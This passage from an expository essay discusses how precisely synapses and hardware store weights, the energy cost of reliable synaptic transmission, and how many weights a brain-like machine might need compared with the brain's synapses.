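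Brain-inspired chips also differ in how precisely they store weights. According to Dasbach and colleagues, the SpiNNaker system uses 16-bit integers, while BrainScaleS uses 6 bits.

### The energy cost of reliable synapses

Synapses might be coarse because precision takes too much energy. In *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024) considered four ways to make a synapse's response more consistent from one spike to the next without changing its average strength. They calculated how much more energy each would take as the standard deviation of the response, σ, falls. The last column below uses a 9.8-fold reduction in σ, which corresponds to going from 4.7 to 8 bits.

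| Source of the cost | Cost is proportional to | Cost of halving the noise | Cost of 9.8 times less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping out the calcium that triggers release | σ^(−1/2) | 1.4 times | 3.1 times |
| Maintaining the membrane of many small packets of transmitter | σ^(−2/3) | 1.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Building the filaments that hold the packets | σ^(−4/3) | 2.5 times | 21 times |
| Transporting the packets | σ^(−2) | 4 times | 97 times |

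Transport costs grow at the same rate as the number of duplicate synapses, because both are proportional to the number of independent units the cell averages. Nobody knows which of the four costs is largest. A computer needs only 1.7 times as much memory to go from 4.7 to 8 bits. Added precision therefore takes relatively fewer resources in a machine than in the brain, and a machine need not copy the brain's balance between synapse number and reliability. However, all four costs concern transmission noise, not the number of strengths a synapse can store.

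Malkin and colleagues then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits while penalising them for reliable synapses. Accuracy rose as the networks used more energy to make synapses reliable. For the same energy, networks were considerably more accurate when each synapse could have its own noise level than when all had to share one. Synapses became most reliable where a small error did the most harm. A minority of synapses can therefore need much more precision than the average number of bits suggests, as in artificial networks that keep some components at 8 bits.

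A machine might also have to store each synapse's reliability. In the trained networks, the least variable synapses had more active inputs and changed more slowly during learning, as expected if each synapse tracked the uncertainty in its strength. Malkin and colleagues leave open whether real synapses use this uncertainty or only appear to because they save energy. If they use it, each synapse needs two numbers instead of one, which favours the hidden-cost reading.

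Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021), in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, also found it useful to give each synapse in their network a second number, the probability of releasing transmitter, alongside its strength. This probability rose when learning required large changes at that synapse and fell otherwise. They measured energy use by average synaptic strength, taken over both successful and failed releases.

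Networks that learned their release probabilities extracted more information per unit of energy than networks with perfectly reliable synapses. Unreliability saved energy only when learning determined which synapses were unreliable, since networks with the same average release probability at every synapse did worse than the reliable ones.

After training, most synapses had low release probabilities and a few had high ones. Removing the low-probability synapses first did much less damage than removing synapses at random. This favours the surplus reading for running a trained network, since a machine could drop many of the low-probability synapses. The evidence on learning favours the hidden-cost reading. When Schug and colleagues made high-probability synapses harder to change, the network retained old tasks better while it learned new ones.

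Recordings from synapses also suggest that the brain gives up some information to save energy. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* reports that, at synapses relaying signals from the eye to the thalamus, larger currents would have carried more information, but currents of the natural size carried the most information per unit of energy. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* reports the same result at the next synapse on the way to the visual cortex. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020) review the theory in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* and conclude that noise increases the total information transmitted only under restricted conditions, but can increase the information per release under a wider range of conditions.

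Space may impose a similar trade-off. In *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off*, a model synapse always transmitted more information when it had more packets of transmitter ready for release, but real synapses from CA3 cells have only about ten. The researchers suggest that, because the cortex has limited volume, it may do better with many small, unreliable synapses than with fewer large, reliable ones. This is the most direct version of the surplus reading, but they offer it as a conjecture.

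Hardware faces different limits from biology. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (Primavera and Shainline, 2021) analyses a brain-scale machine that sends each spike as a pulse of light. If a detector has a 70% chance of catching each photon, an average of 7 photons per pulse is enough to register 99% of spikes, whereas biological synapses transmit 5 to 80%. Registering 50% of spikes would take about one photon per pulse, so reaching 99% takes about seven times as much light at the detector. Every 3.3 extra photons per pulse reduce the number of missed spikes tenfold.

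### How many synapses a machine could leave out

Some artificial networks already do a great deal with far fewer weights than the brain has synapses. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, has about a trillion weights, 100 to 1,000 times fewer. That fits the surplus reading, but the network and the brain do different sets of tasks. The network doesn't control a body, for instance, or keep learning from each day's experience.

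If a machine needed a hundredth as many weights as the brain has synapses, greater precision could explain only a small part of the difference. In a perceptron with non-negative weights, replacing two-level synapses with weights of unlimited precision would reduce the number needed by less than half. The precision scaling law for language models implies an even smaller reduction when the starting point is 4-bit weights.

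Letting a machine revisit its data could save more, because it might then need far fewer weights. A perceptron with weights of ±1 that learns a fixed set of patterns can in principle store about 30 times as many patterns per weight as Benna and Fusi's perceptron, which saw each pattern only once. But the machine would have to store the old examples and go through them again whenever it learned something new.
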